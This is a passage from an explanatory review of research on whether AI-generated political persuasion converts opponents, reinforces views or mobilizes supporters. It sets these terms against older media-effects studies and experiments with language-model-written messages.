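# Does AI-generated persuasion change minds or mostly mobilize people who already agree?

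## Conversion, reinforcement and mobilization: what each means and how to measure it

Political persuasion is the attempt to change what people think about a candidate or policy, or what they do about it. In the 2020s, campaigns, governments and others gained two new tools for it. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write arguments and hold conversations in ordinary prose. Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered videos, recordings and images that show real people doing or saying things they never did or said. Both make it cheap to produce persuasive material in very large quantities.

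The political effect of AI-generated persuasion depends on whom it influences. If it wins over opponents, it could build a majority for a cause that lacks one. If it only hardens existing views, the two camps stay the same size but move further apart. If it brings out supporters who would otherwise have stayed home, it could decide an election without changing anyone's opinion of the candidates. Political scientists have long argued over whether ordinary campaigns win by persuading undecided voters or by turning out their core partisans. *Even the Geeks are Polarized*, an essay on American elections, traces that dispute back to the 1940s.

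### The terms

Suppose two candidates, A and B, are running for office. Ruth, a voter, places herself at 40 on a scale from 0 (certain to back B) to 100 (certain to back A), so she leans towards B. That 40 is her *prior attitude*, what she thought before any message reached her.

If a message for A moves Ruth from 40 to 45, her attitude has changed, though she still prefers B. *Attitude change* is any shift in opinion that a message causes, whatever the person thought before. Most studies of AI persuasion measure this. *Conversion* is an attitude change that takes someone from one side to the other, such as a move from 40 to 55. *Reinforcement* strengthens the preference someone already has, as when a message for B moves Ruth from 40 to 25. If a message for A moves her to 25, the opposite of its intended effect, researchers call that *backfire* or backlash.

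*Activation* turns an undecided voter's latent leaning into a settled choice. Suppose Ruth told a pollster in June that she had no idea how to vote, although she has voted for B's party at most elections of her life. By October, the campaign has led her to settle on B. This isn't conversion, because her voting history already made B her most likely choice in June.

*Mobilization* is a change in what Ruth does, and her place on the scale need not move. She prefers B throughout and had meant to skip the election, but votes because a message urged her to. Signing a petition or giving money to a cause she already likes also counts. The other categories come from Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet's *Erie County Study, 1940*, which followed changes in voting intentions in one Ohio county.

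Writers sometimes use "mobilization" to mean reinforcement. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary in *Nature*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) report that chatbots were better at persuading a candidate's opponents than at "mobilizing" existing supporters. That comparison is based on candidate preference on a scale from 0 to 100. A supporter who moves up this scale has been reinforced, but may be no more likely to vote.

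One advertisement for A can have different effects on different people. It might convert Ruth, prompt her neighbour, who already liked A, to vote, and annoy a third voter so much that he turns out for B. A message can also move one person's attitudes in different directions, so someone it angers may still be persuaded. Coppock (2019), in *Persuasion in Parallel*, imagines a progressive whose uncle argues over a holiday dinner for a wall on the Mexican border. Without that argument, she would have rated the wall at 2 out of 100, other spending on border security at 20, and her uncle at 90. After the dinner, she rates them at 1, 25 and 8.

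Law (2020), in *Decomposing political advertising effects on vote choices*, tracked people's monthly voting intentions before the 2008 US presidential election. Law estimated that about 60 to 70% of the effect of television advertising was persuasion, meaning a changed choice of candidate, and the rest was mobilization.

### What an experiment has to record

No researcher can observe Coppock's dinner both with and without the uncle, so researchers use randomized experiments instead. They randomly assign participants to see either the message (the treatment group) or nothing, or something on an unrelated subject (the control group). Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a later difference between them that is larger than chance would produce is the effect of the message.

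That gives an average, which doesn't show who moved or how far. Suppose a message for A raises average support for A by 3 points on a 100-point scale. Everyone may have moved 3 points, in which case hardly anyone changed sides. Or one person in twenty may have moved 60 points while the rest ignored the message, which would mean many converts. It may also be that only people who already backed A moved.

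To tell these cases apart, researchers need to ask about each participant's attitude before showing the message, because an answer given afterwards may already reflect it. They also need to report results separately for supporters and opponents, since similar average effects can mean different things politically. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found that written messages from language models moved people by about 2 to 4 points out of 100, and their exploratory analyses showed larger effects among people already somewhat in favour. The chatbots that Vargiu and Nai describe moved Americans by a similar 2 to 3 points, but mostly among people who opposed the candidate.

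Some experiments separate persuasion from reinforcement by using only *counter-attitudinal* messages, which argue against whatever the participant believed at the start. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used this design, so any movement towards its messages was movement away from the participant's earlier position and could not be reinforcement.

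Opponents can move toward a candidate without converting. In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), chatbots argued for presidential candidates. One of the paper's referees pointed out that a voter who moves from 100 to 98 has conceded very little, and asked for a separate analysis of people who crossed 50. Some people in a control group will also cross, because they reconsider or answer carelessly, so the useful measure is the difference in crossing rates between the treatment and control groups. The midpoint is also ambiguous. Nai and Vargiu, who also refereed the paper, asked whether a 50 meant equal support for the candidates, equal dislike or a lack of interest.

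Measuring mobilization requires a record of behaviour. Researchers can observe petition signatures and donations directly, as Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) did in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, and can check turnout in public records. Those records list who voted but not how they voted, as Bailey, Hopkins and Rogers (2013) explain in *Unresponsive and Unpersuaded*, so researchers have to ask people about vote choice by telephone. The people who answer may not resemble everyone on the list. Bailey and colleagues studied 56,000 registered voters in Wisconsin in 2008, some of whom had been randomly assigned to receive visits, calls or letters on behalf of Barack Obama. The follow-up survey reached 12,442 of them. Among people who had never voted before, those assigned to canvassing were 3.9 percentage points less likely to respond, so the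 two groups, which had matched at the outset, no longer matched among respondents.

The setting matters as much as the questions. In a *survey experiment*, researchers pay people to fill in a questionnaire that contains the message. Almost everyone in the treatment group sees it, and researchers can measure their prior attitudes a few minutes earlier. In a *field experiment*, people receive the message during their ordinary lives, and many never notice it. The organization behind the Wisconsin campaign reported contact rates of 20% for canvassing and 14% for phone calls, but Bailey and colleagues had to include everyone on the lists in their analysis because they had no record of who had opened the door. If a fifth of the people on a list hear an argument and move by 5 points, the average for the whole list moves by 1 point.

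Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, ran a survey experiment and a field experiment in the same sample. A single openly persuasive conversation inside a survey moved opinion about ten times as far as eight weeks of covert argument from a chatbot that people used for everyday tasks. Both results are valid because a survey experiment estimates the effect of a message on people who are paying attention to it, while a field experiment estimates the effect of an attempt at persuasion on a population.

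### Units of measurement and the ceiling problem

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, or one step on a scale from 0 to 100, so support that goes from 40% to 45% has risen by 5 points. A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely people's answers spread around their average, so an effect of 0.1 SD is small compared with the existing differences between people. Coppock's rule of thumb is that an opinion article or video advertisement has an effect of about 5 points, or 0.1 SD.

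The same result can look large or small depending on the unit. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the open conversation was about a universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It moved people by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points on a five-point scale. The shift was 21 percentage points when the researchers treated one question as a hypothetical referendum, counting support as a yes and every other answer, including neutral, as a no. Someone who moved from mild support to neutrality therefore counted as switching from yes to no, so the 21 points are not all conversion in the strict sense.

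"Percentage points" can also mean distance along a scale rather than a share of people. Argyle and colleagues convert shifts of 0.05 to 0.08 of a unit on their attitude scale into 2.5 to 4 points. A 4-point shift in this sense does not mean that 4 people in 100 changed sides.

The scale also makes it hard to compare supporters with opponents. Ruth, at 40, can rise by 60 points, but her neighbour, at 97 for A, can rise by at most 3. Because of this *ceiling problem*, the average effect among people like the neighbour will be small however strongly they respond to the message. A finding that messages work mainly on opponents may therefore be partly an artefact of the scale.

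Coppock gives the real example of President George W. Bush's approval rating, which rose after the attacks of 11 September 2001 from 30% to 81% among Democrats and from 88% to 98% among Republicans. The rise among Republicans was much smaller in percentage points, but only 12% of them had not already approved. Their rise equals five-sixths of that 12%, while the rise among Democrats equals a little under three-quarters of the 70% who had not approved.

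Nai and Vargiu suggested a partial remedy, which is for Lin and colleagues to rerun their analysis without the people who started at the very top of the scale for the candidate the chatbot favoured. Everyone left could then move at least a little further towards that candidate, though someone who started at 97 could not move much. A better check is to measure an outcome that can still increase among supporters. For example, a voter who is wholly convinced of a cause may never have signed anything for it. Turnout is also limited as a measure, however, because someone who already votes at every election cannot be mobilized to vote. Bailey and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who vote only sometimes responded most.

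### What conversion and mobilization are worth in votes

Suppose Ruth's district has 1,000 people, of whom 450 favour A, 450 favour B and 100 do not vote. If 60% of each side turns out, A and B tie at 270 votes each.

Now suppose a message for A converts 4% of B's supporters, or 18 people, who keep voting at the same rate as before. On average, B loses 10.8 votes and A gains 10.8, so A leads by 21.6. Each convert who votes adds two votes to A's lead, because A gains a vote and B loses one, while each mobilized supporter adds only one. To reach the same lead by mobilization alone, A would have to raise turnout among its own 450 supporters from 60% to 64.8%.

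| What happens | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No message | 270 | 270 | 0 |
| 18 of B's supporters convert | 280.8 | 259.2 | 21.6 |
| The same 18 lose faith in B and stay at home | 270 | 259.2 | 10.8 |
| Turnout on A's side rises to 64.8% | 291.6 | 270 | 21.6 |

Converting a B voter counts double only if that person votes for their new side. If they become disillusioned with B and don't vote, half the gain disappears. Reinforcement adds to these totals only if it keeps a wavering supporter from defecting or makes a supporter more likely to vote.

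The 4% assumption is also high. It lifts A's share of the vote from 50% to 52%, while Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising at less than one percentage point. Conversion is more cost-effective for a campaign than mobilization only if winning over one of B's voters costs less than twice as much as getting one more of A's supporters to vote.

### Persuasiveness and reach

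The example also assumes that everyone sees the message. If only a quarter of B supporters see it, and it converts 4% of those who do, A's lead shrinks from 21.6 votes to 5.4. A less persuasive message that reaches all B supporters and converts 2% of them produces a lead of 10.8 votes, twice as large. The total effect depends on both how persuasive a message is to those who see it and how many people see it.

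Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that the number of people a message reaches usually matters more than how persuasive it is, because reach varies much more. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also acknowledges that a highly persuasive AI system may still fail to reach the people it is instructed to persuade.

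Getting people to listen also costs money, which survey experiments leave out because the researchers have already paid for participants' attention. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to include that cost in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. They divided persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it, and estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for conventional campaigning. However, conventional methods were still much easier to scale in 2025.

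A message's effect also depends on who sees it. A message that could convert B's supporters won't do so if only A's supporters see it, and an appeal to go and vote for A adds to A's total only if it reaches people who already like A and might otherwise have stayed at home.

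## What research on newspapers, broadcasting and campaign advertising found

Between the world wars, many critics of propaganda feared that politicians could use newspapers and radio to sway whole populations. Lowery and De Fleur (1983), in *Milestones in Mass Communication Research*, call this the "magic bullet" theory, because it held that a message struck everyone in much the same way. The Erie County study, which Lazarsfeld, Berelson and Gaudet published in 1944 as *The People's Choice*, did much to discredit it.

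### Erie County, 1940

In May 1940, interviewers called at every fourth house in the county. The researchers drew four matched groups of 600 from the roughly 3,000 people interviewed. Interviewers questioned one group, the panel, every month until just after the November election, in which Franklin Roosevelt beat the Republican Wendell Willkie. They interviewed each of the other three groups only once more, in July, August or October, to check whether repeated questioning was changing the panel's answers, and found that it made little difference.

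Interviewing the same people repeatedly reveals changes that separate polls miss. *Panelové šetření* (Jeřábek, 2000), a Czech account of the study, gives a hypothetical example. Over a campaign, support for the Republicans stays at 40%, support for the Democrats rises from 35% to 45%, and the undecided share falls from 25% to 15%. A tenth of the electorate could have moved from undecided to Democratic while nobody else changed. But the same totals would appear if 35% of voters had changed their answers and most of the changes had cancelled out.

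The researchers concluded that the campaign had reinforced 53% of the Erie County panel, activated 14% and converted 8%. They classed another 9% as partly converted and found no effect on the remaining 16%.

Activation was largely predictable from people's circumstances. The researchers estimated each person's likely politics from their wealth, religion and whether they lived in town or in the country. Of the people whose circumstances pointed most strongly to the Republicans, 74% backed the Republican candidate, compared with 17% of those whose circumstances pointed most strongly to the Democrats. Among people who were undecided in May, about two-thirds of those with a Republican profile chose Willkie, and about three-quarters of those with a Democratic profile chose Roosevelt.

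Most people who switched parties had little interest in the election and were under conflicting pressures. Few were thoughtful independents weighing the arguments. Prosperity, for example, was typical of Republicans and Catholicism of Democrats, so a prosperous Catholic was pulled both ways. The campaign also struggled to reach anyone it might convert, because the same people followed it closely on the radio and in print, and most of them had already decided. Panel members mentioned political conversations more often than anything they had heard on the radio or read. The researchers therefore proposed a "two-step flow", in which ideas pass from the media to well-informed "opinion leaders" and from them to everyone else.

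### The "minimal effects" view and what the panel could not show

Joseph Klapper's *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960) reviewed two decades of such research and concluded that the media mostly reinforce what people already think. People choose material they expect to agree with, interpret it to fit what they already believe and forget much of what doesn't fit. Their families and friends also usually share their views. Klapper allowed for exceptions, such as new issues on which people had not yet formed an opinion. His conclusion became known as the "minimal effects" view. That name describes conversion better than the campaign's overall effect, since Lazarsfeld and colleagues thought the campaign had reinforced or activated two-thirds of their panel.

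But the panel could not establish that the campaign had caused any of this. The three extra groups controlled for the effect of the interviews, but everyone in the county lived through the campaign, so there was no unexposed group for comparison. The people classed as reinforced supported the same candidate in May and October, and the interviews could not show how many of them would have done so without the campaign.

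The count of converts has the same problem. Republican material in the local media outnumbered Democratic material by more than two to one, and about three times as many panel members switched to the Republicans as to the Democrats. The media may have persuaded the people who switched to the Republicans, or they may have disliked the idea of a third term for Roosevelt and would have left the Democrats anyway.

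Six months is also a short time to look for conversion. Jeřábek reports that 21% of people who had supported the Democrats in 1936 changed their preference before May 1940, when the monthly interviews began, and only 8% did so during the campaign. The study covered a single county before television, at a time when most voters identified strongly with a party. Maxwell McCombs, in the foreword to Lowery and De Fleur's book, warns against treating the study's results as general laws of mass communication.

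### Zaller's model: receiving a message and accepting it

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion*, John Zaller (1992) proposed a model of why some people change their minds and others don't. In it, a message has to meet two conditions to persuade someone.

To be persuaded by a message, people must first come across it and understand it, then accept it. The more attention they pay to politics, the more likely they are to receive the message. They reject arguments that clash with their values or party loyalties, but only if they know enough about politics to notice the clash. For example, voters who follow politics may dismiss an argument for a tax plan because they recognize the plan as that of a candidate they oppose, while voters who don't may find the same argument reasonable.

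The arguments people accept stay in memory as what Zaller calls "considerations". When a pollster asks for an opinion, people answer from whichever considerations come to mind. A campaign can therefore shift someone's answer by adding new considerations, even if the person never consciously reconsiders the question.

The chance that a message changes someone's mind is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it if they do. The figures below are invented to illustrate this for a message that runs against people's loyalties.

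| Attention to politics | Receive the message | Accept it, if received | Change their minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| Medium | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| High | 90% | 10% | 9% |

People who pay moderate attention to politics change most. The most attentive are most likely to receive the message but also most likely to resist it, and the least attentive would be easy to persuade but rarely hear it. If everyone received the message, the last column would read 60%, 40% and 10%, and the least attentive would change most. A survey experiment delivers the message to almost everyone in it, so it can greatly exaggerate the effect the message would have on people who normally ignore politics.

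The model also explains how a campaign can reinforce both sides' views at once. When both parties campaign heavily, attentive Democrats and Republicans each accept their own party's arguments and reject the other's, so the two groups move further apart even though no message has backfired.

### Experiments with real campaigns

From the late 1990s, political scientists began working with campaigns to randomize who received visits, calls and letters, which supplied the comparison group that the Erie County study lacked. *What Election Campaigns Need to Learn to Persuade Voters* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) summarized 49 of these field experiments, including nine that Kalla and Broockman had run with Working America, an organization linked to the main American trade union federation. Their best estimate of the direct effect of campaign contact on people's choice of candidate in a general election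 was zero.

They found exceptions. Contact early in a campaign sometimes changed people's preferences, but the effect had usually disappeared by election day, and the same methods tended to stop working as the election approached. Persuasion was also easier in primaries and votes on ballot measures, where voters can't use a party label to decide. This fits Zaller's account, since voters without that label have more trouble noticing that an argument comes from the other side.

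Some campaigns did better by finding out who was persuadable. Working America ran small experiments early on and then concentrated on the kinds of voters who had responded. Compared with choosing targets from polls and intuition, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in one state's presidential race and 9.3 more in a Senate race in another state. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, another group wrote to voters who had said in a survey that they supported abortion rights, and told them that the sitting senator did not. The letter changed votes. But Kalla and Broockman point out that few campaigns both face an incumbent who disagrees with many of his own supporters on such an issue and can identify those supporters by name.

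Few of these experiments tested television advertising, which takes most of the money. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck's *The small effects of political advertising are small* (2020) reports 59 survey experiments on 49 television advertisements, with 34,000 people, during the 2016 presidential campaign. In each of 29 weeks, the researchers showed new samples of Americans either one or two current campaign advertisements or an advertisement for car insurance.

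An advertisement moved people's rating of a candidate in the intended direction by an average of 0.049 points on a five-point scale. The effect on voting intention was 0.7 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero. Researchers have since used results like these as a benchmark for chatbots.

Coppock, Hill and Vavreck found little sign that large effects were cancelling out, for example because advertisements won over some viewers and enraged others. Attack advertisements worked about as well as positive ones, and independents were no easier to move than partisans. The largest effect in any single week was a modest 0.43 points on the five-point scale, according to the *Errata On Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), Science Advances 6(36)*.

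However, Democrats' ratings of the candidates shifted about 0.11 points towards their own party after pro-Democratic advertisements and barely moved after pro-Republican ones. Among Republicans, both kinds of advertisement had similar effects, too small to distinguish from zero. The clearest effect on any party's supporters was therefore to reinforce the preference they already had.

These experiments measured the effect of seeing one more advertisement in a year when television stations broadcast them hundreds of thousands of times. If each additional viewing has a similar effect, a whole campaign could have a much larger one. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) came closer to testing this with a field experiment that randomized online advertisements across voting precincts, delivering more than 1.1 million views, and compared the official results. The estimated effect on the Democratic vote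 share was small and fairly precise.

### Advertising that changes who votes

Jörg Spenkuch and David Toniatti (2018), in *Political Advertising and Election Results*, used a different method and found a larger effect. They compared neighbouring counties in different television markets during the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012. American television markets follow county borders, so neighbours on either side of a border can see very different numbers of political advertisements. Where one party's advertising advantage was one standard deviation larger, its lead in the vote was about half a percentage point larger.

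Total turnout hardly changed, but a second analysis, based on millions of observations of individual voters, pointed to a change in who voted. In the vote totals, such a change can look like persuasion. If an advertisement brings out 100 of A's supporters and leads 100 of B's to stay at home, turnout is the same and A gains 200 votes on B, even though nobody has switched candidates.

This conflicts with Law's estimate that most of the effect of television advertising in 2008 was persuasion. Law relied on what people said they meant to do, while Spenkuch and Toniatti used election results and turnout records. The records are better evidence of who voted, but stated intentions are better evidence of whom each person voted for, so it remains unsettled how much television advertising persuades and how much it mobilizes.

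*Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* (2026) cites a large field experiment that found a similar pattern online. A social media campaign had no average effect on turnout but changed turnout within particular groups of voters. The 2026 study itself is about messages meant to discourage people from voting.

Direct appeals to vote can have much larger effects. Alan Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer ran an experiment with 180,000 households before Michigan's August 2006 primary, reported in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout* (2008). Turnout was 29.7% among people who received no letter. A letter reminding people of their civic duty raised it to 31.5%. Another letter, which listed which members of the household and which of their neighbours had voted in the past and promised an updated list after the election, raised it to 37.8%.

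Official records show that a single letter raised turnout by between 1.8 and 8.1 percentage points. The more effective letter relied on the threat of embarrassment and contained no argument about any candidate. Turnout also had plenty of room to rise, because seven in ten people would otherwise have skipped this primary. In a presidential election, far fewer habitual voters stay at home, and Kalla and Broockman note that a campaign may run out of supporters to mobilize before it has enough votes to win.

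### How long persuasion lasts

Timing matters more for a message meant to change opinions than for a letter that arrives days before a vote. In 2006, Gerber and colleagues randomly assigned about $2 million of advertising for the governor of Texas across the state's media markets and surveyed voters by phone every day. The advertisements strongly affected voting preferences, but the effect had largely disappeared a week later.

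Effects on policy opinions seem to last somewhat longer. Coppock estimates that between a third and a half of the effect remains after ten days. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Persuasion*, tested clips from two partisan news channels on whether the government should break up large technology companies. From a list of nine companies, people who watched a clip in favour from MSNBC, a left-leaning channel, wanted to break up 0.49 more on average than people who watched a cookery video. A week later the difference was 0.23. A clip from the conservative channel Fox News reduced the number by 0.31. A week later the reduction was 0.11, which could have been due to chance.

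Baum and colleagues chose the issue of breaking up these companies partly because each party has politicians on both sides. Opinions on it are probably easier to change than preferences between presidential candidates. Fewer people also hear the opposing case every day afterward, which may be why such effects fade more slowly than those of campaign advertisements.

A message whose effect fades could still matter if people see similar messages every day. In an earlier experiment on legalizing marijuana, Baum and colleagues tried to find out whether a second article added to the effect of the first. Each of the nine combinations of articles had at most 148 participants, so the estimates were too imprecise to settle the question. The researchers calculated that a proper test would need an unrealistic number of participants.

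*How Social Media Creators Shape Mass Politics* (Chmel and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment during the 2024 US election that exposed people to content for months rather than once or twice. The researchers encouraged Americans aged 18 to 45 to follow five progressive creators on Instagram, TikTok or YouTube from August to December. Some participants were assigned creators who mostly discussed politics, and others were assigned creators who mostly discussed other topics. The researchers paid some participants to answer regular quizzes on what the creators had posted.

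The participants who had these incentives adopted more liberal policy positions around the time of the election. The mainly political creators influenced vote choice more, but the mainly apolitical ones had a larger effect per political video, and participants found them more trustworthy. The effects were larger than those usually found for campaign contact or partisan news. This resembles the two-step flow of 1940, with creators as the opinion leaders. However, reach is usually a problem, and without the incentives many participants might never have watched enough to be influenced.

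### Do people resist what they don't want to hear?

Klapper and Zaller both thought that prior beliefs do much to block persuasion. Psychologists went further with the theory of *motivated reasoning*, which holds that people readily accept evidence if they like its conclusion and look for faults in it if they don't. In its strongest form, the theory predicts that arguments will backfire, because someone who has just thought of several objections to an argument may end up more confident in their original view.

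In the classic experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper (1979) showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it did not. Both groups said they had become more convinced of their original view. But participants judged for themselves how much their views had changed, and because everyone read both studies, there was no control group for comparison. When Coppock and Andrew Guess repeated the study with random assignment, the two sides' views did not move further apart.

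Coppock's alternative is "persuasion in parallel", the idea that a given argument moves people in the same direction and by about the same small amount, even when they start from very different positions. One example is an opinion article of about 1,000 words in which the Republican senator Rand Paul argued for a flat income tax of 14.5% and offered little evidence. Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned some people to read it, then asked everyone to rate their support for a flat tax on a seven-point scale.

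They ran the experiment once with about 1,000 Americans recruited online and once with policy professionals such as congressional staff, journalists and lawyers. Without the article, Republicans favoured the flat tax more than Democrats did, by over a point in the online sample and by about 2.5 points among the professionals. In both samples, the article moved both Democrats and Republicans between half a point and a full point towards the tax. On a 0-to-100 scale, that would be 8 to 17 points, well above Coppock's own rule of thumb of 5. These averages don't show how many Democrats went from opposing the tax to supporting it.

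Kim (2025), in *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts*, tried to find out why some researchers see resistance and others don't. In the first of two experiments, 1,514 Americans read an article about either Obamacare, the health insurance law, or an unrelated subject. The Obamacare articles presented either strong or weak evidence that the law was raising or lowering costs.

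Democrats and Republicans both moved towards whatever they read, even when it contradicted their party. Weak evidence moved people less, but it didn't make them more biased. The gap between the parties' support for the law shrank by about 4 percentage points on average. People also didn't retain information that suited their views for longer. After 80 and 160 days, most effects were too small to detect, whichever side the information had favoured.

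The second experiment, with 4,506 people, added hostility. Before reading about the law, participants completed a task designed to make some of them feel more antagonistic towards the other party, and some of the articles contained insults. Under these conditions, people became less receptive to information that contradicted their party and more receptive to information that supported it, and the same articles now left Democrats and Republicans further apart.

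Because Kim randomized the hostility, people in the hostile and calm conditions had, on average, the same knowledge and values. This makes the result unusually good evidence for motivated reasoning. Without randomization, people who reject an argument may know something that makes it implausible, as when a cancer specialist dismisses a story about a herbal cure. Hostility may also help to explain a well-known 2018 experiment in which people who followed opposing political views on Twitter became more entrenched, since they probably saw a good deal of abuse along with the arguments.

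Even without hostility, persuasion that moves both sides equally does little to bring them together. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Coppock's book, the political scientist Diana Mutz asked how opponents could reach agreement if they always moved by the same amount. Jamie Druckman replied that the original gap would largely remain. In the flat-tax experiment, for example, policy professionals from both parties liked the tax more after reading the article, but the two groups were still more than two points apart.

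Andrew Little, another participant, added that motivated reasoning does not have to cause backfire. It may only weaken the effect of unwelcome evidence, which would help explain why the two sides do not converge. On this view, Coppock's results are evidence against backfire but not against motivated reasoning.

John Sides, also in the discussion, questioned how much these experiments reveal about ordinary politics. They make people read arguments, often without any sign of which party supports them, which most real political messages have. Outside the laboratory, the views of Democrats and Republicans often move in parallel, as they did when support for same-sex marriage rose in both parties. On abortion, however, the parties' average views were almost identical in the 1970s and 1980s and have since moved far apart.

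That divergence can arise without backfire. Some of it may come from people changing parties to match their views on abortion. Democrats and Republicans will also grow further apart if they hear different arguments and each group responds in the ordinary way, by moving a little towards what it hears.

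## Written political messages produced by language models

The first experiments on AI persuasion used the same design as earlier studies of opinion articles and advertisements, except that a language model wrote the text. Participants read a short message, could not reply to it, and then answered questions about their views.

### Propaganda from GPT-3

In December 2021, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues compared real propaganda with imitations by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). They took six English-language articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns from Iran or Russia. For each topic, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two from the original and three propaganda articles on other subjects as style examples, then had it write three new articles.

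They then asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with the articles' main claims, including that Saudi Arabia had committed to help pay for the wall on the Mexican border and that most American drone strikes in the Middle East had targeted civilians. Among people who had read nothing on the topic, 24.4% agreed, compared with 47.4% of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5% of those who read GPT-3's version. Two of the 18 AI articles failed to make the intended claim. Without those two, agreement among readers of GPT-3's version rose to 45.6%, and the remaining gap with the original propaganda could have been due to chance.

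The increase of 19 percentage points is much larger than the effects of campaign advertising, but it measures agreement with a factual claim, and few participants can have thought much about Saudi funding for the wall before. Goldstein and colleagues did not ask participants about each claim before they read the article. Some of the extra 19 in every 100 may have disagreed beforehand, but most probably had no opinion. The experiment is good evidence that AI text can give people a belief they lacked, but weak evidence that it can change the minds of people who disagree.

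*Generative propaganda* (2025), a study of a state-backed disinformation site called DC Weekly, found that AI tools helped the site publish more articles on a wider range of subjects.

### Who moved in Bai and colleagues' experiments

For *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai and colleagues ran three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022 and recorded participants' views beforehand. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 wrote messages of roughly 200 to 300 words in favour of six policies. For two of these, a ban on smoking in public places and a ban on assault weapons, the researchers also paid ordinary people to write messages, with a $100 bonus for the most persuasive. Another group each read five of the AI messages and picked the one they thought would work best. The control group read about something unrelated, such as the history of skiing.

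The table gives the increase in support compared with the control group, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Policy | AI message | Human message | AI message that a person picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking ban | 3.6 | 3.4 | 5.0 |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Carbon tax, child tax credit, paid parental leave, automatic voter registration (average) | 3.2 | not tested | not tested |

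The differences between the AI and human messages were small enough to be due to chance. In the weapons experiment, about 94% of the people who read an AI message thought a human had written it. Readers did notice a difference in style, and rated the AI authors as better informed, more logical and less angry, and the human authors as more inclined to tell stories.

*AI rivals humans in political persuasion*, an article on Stanford's website, reports that the messages most strongly affected people who already supported the policies. It adds that Robb Willer, one of the researchers, sees a risk that such messages will increase polarization by reinforcing existing beliefs.

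The paper gives this reading some support. In the smoking and weapons experiments, the effect of an AI message grew by 0.05 points for each additional point of prior support. If someone who started at 50 moved by 2.5 points, someone who started at 20 would have moved by 1 point and someone who started at 80 by 4. The ceiling problem can't explain this, because it makes effects on supporters look smaller. The researchers also excluded people who started above 95.

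However, the evidence that opponents moved less than supporters is thin. The analysis was exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to it in advance, and it covered only two of the three experiments. The human messages showed no such pattern. Neither did the AI messages that people had picked from the same pool as the others, where the pattern should also have appeared if AI writing had a special tendency to reinforce. Democrats also responded more than Republicans, and since all the messages argued for bans, one of them on a type of gun, it is hard to separate the effect of party from that of prior opinion. "Reinforced" is a fair description of what happened to supporters, but the data do not show that opponents were immune.

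In *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested messages from 24 models on 25,982 Americans and estimated that a message from a model of average size moved opinion by 5.8 points. Larger models were more persuasive, but with sharply diminishing returns. Some fairly small models wrote messages about as persuasive as those of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then among the most advanced models, and no model's messages were significantly more persuasive than the comparison messages written by human researchers. Whether the text was coherent and on topic seemed to explain much of the gap between weak and strong models. The experiment tested the effect of size in models from 2024 or earlier, so it provides little evidence about what newer training methods can achieve.

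At the other extreme, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4 texts on ten divisive issues were no more persuasive than neutral text. With 835 people spread over five groups, the experiment could have missed a small effect. A model that the researchers had trained on persuasive arguments moved people 0.30 SD more than the same model without that training. The differences between the five kinds of text also depended on people's initial attitudes.

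### Messages that argue against the reader

The counter-attitudinal messages in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* came from two experiments in May 2024, each with more than 1,800 Americans. One was about immigration and the other about teachers bringing their social and political views into the classroom. Argyle and colleagues recorded each person's position and then had GPT-4 argue for the other side in one of four ways:

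- a single generic message;
- a single message tailored to the person's background, including age, religion, occupation and party;
- a conversation of six turns in which GPT-4 argued its case directly;
- a "motivational interview" of the same length, a technique from counselling in which the interviewer offers no arguments and asks questions that help people find their own reasons to change.

People moved towards GPT-4's position by about 2.5 to 4 points out of 100, compared with control groups that read or chatted about board games. The exception was the motivational interview on immigration, which had no clear effect. People also became more willing to vote for a hypothetical candidate who held the position GPT-4 had argued for. Neither tailoring nor conversation added much to the effect of a single generic message, even though the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of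 about 2 points.

So AI text can move people away from a view they hold. This is evidence that it does more than reinforce existing views, and it fits Coppock's finding that an argument shifts both supporters and opponents. However, more than a quarter of the participants started out neutral and had no position to abandon. Moving closer to their opponents' views also did not generally make people respect those opponents more. Only the conversations about teaching increased respect, perhaps because GPT-4 often appealed to tolerance in them.

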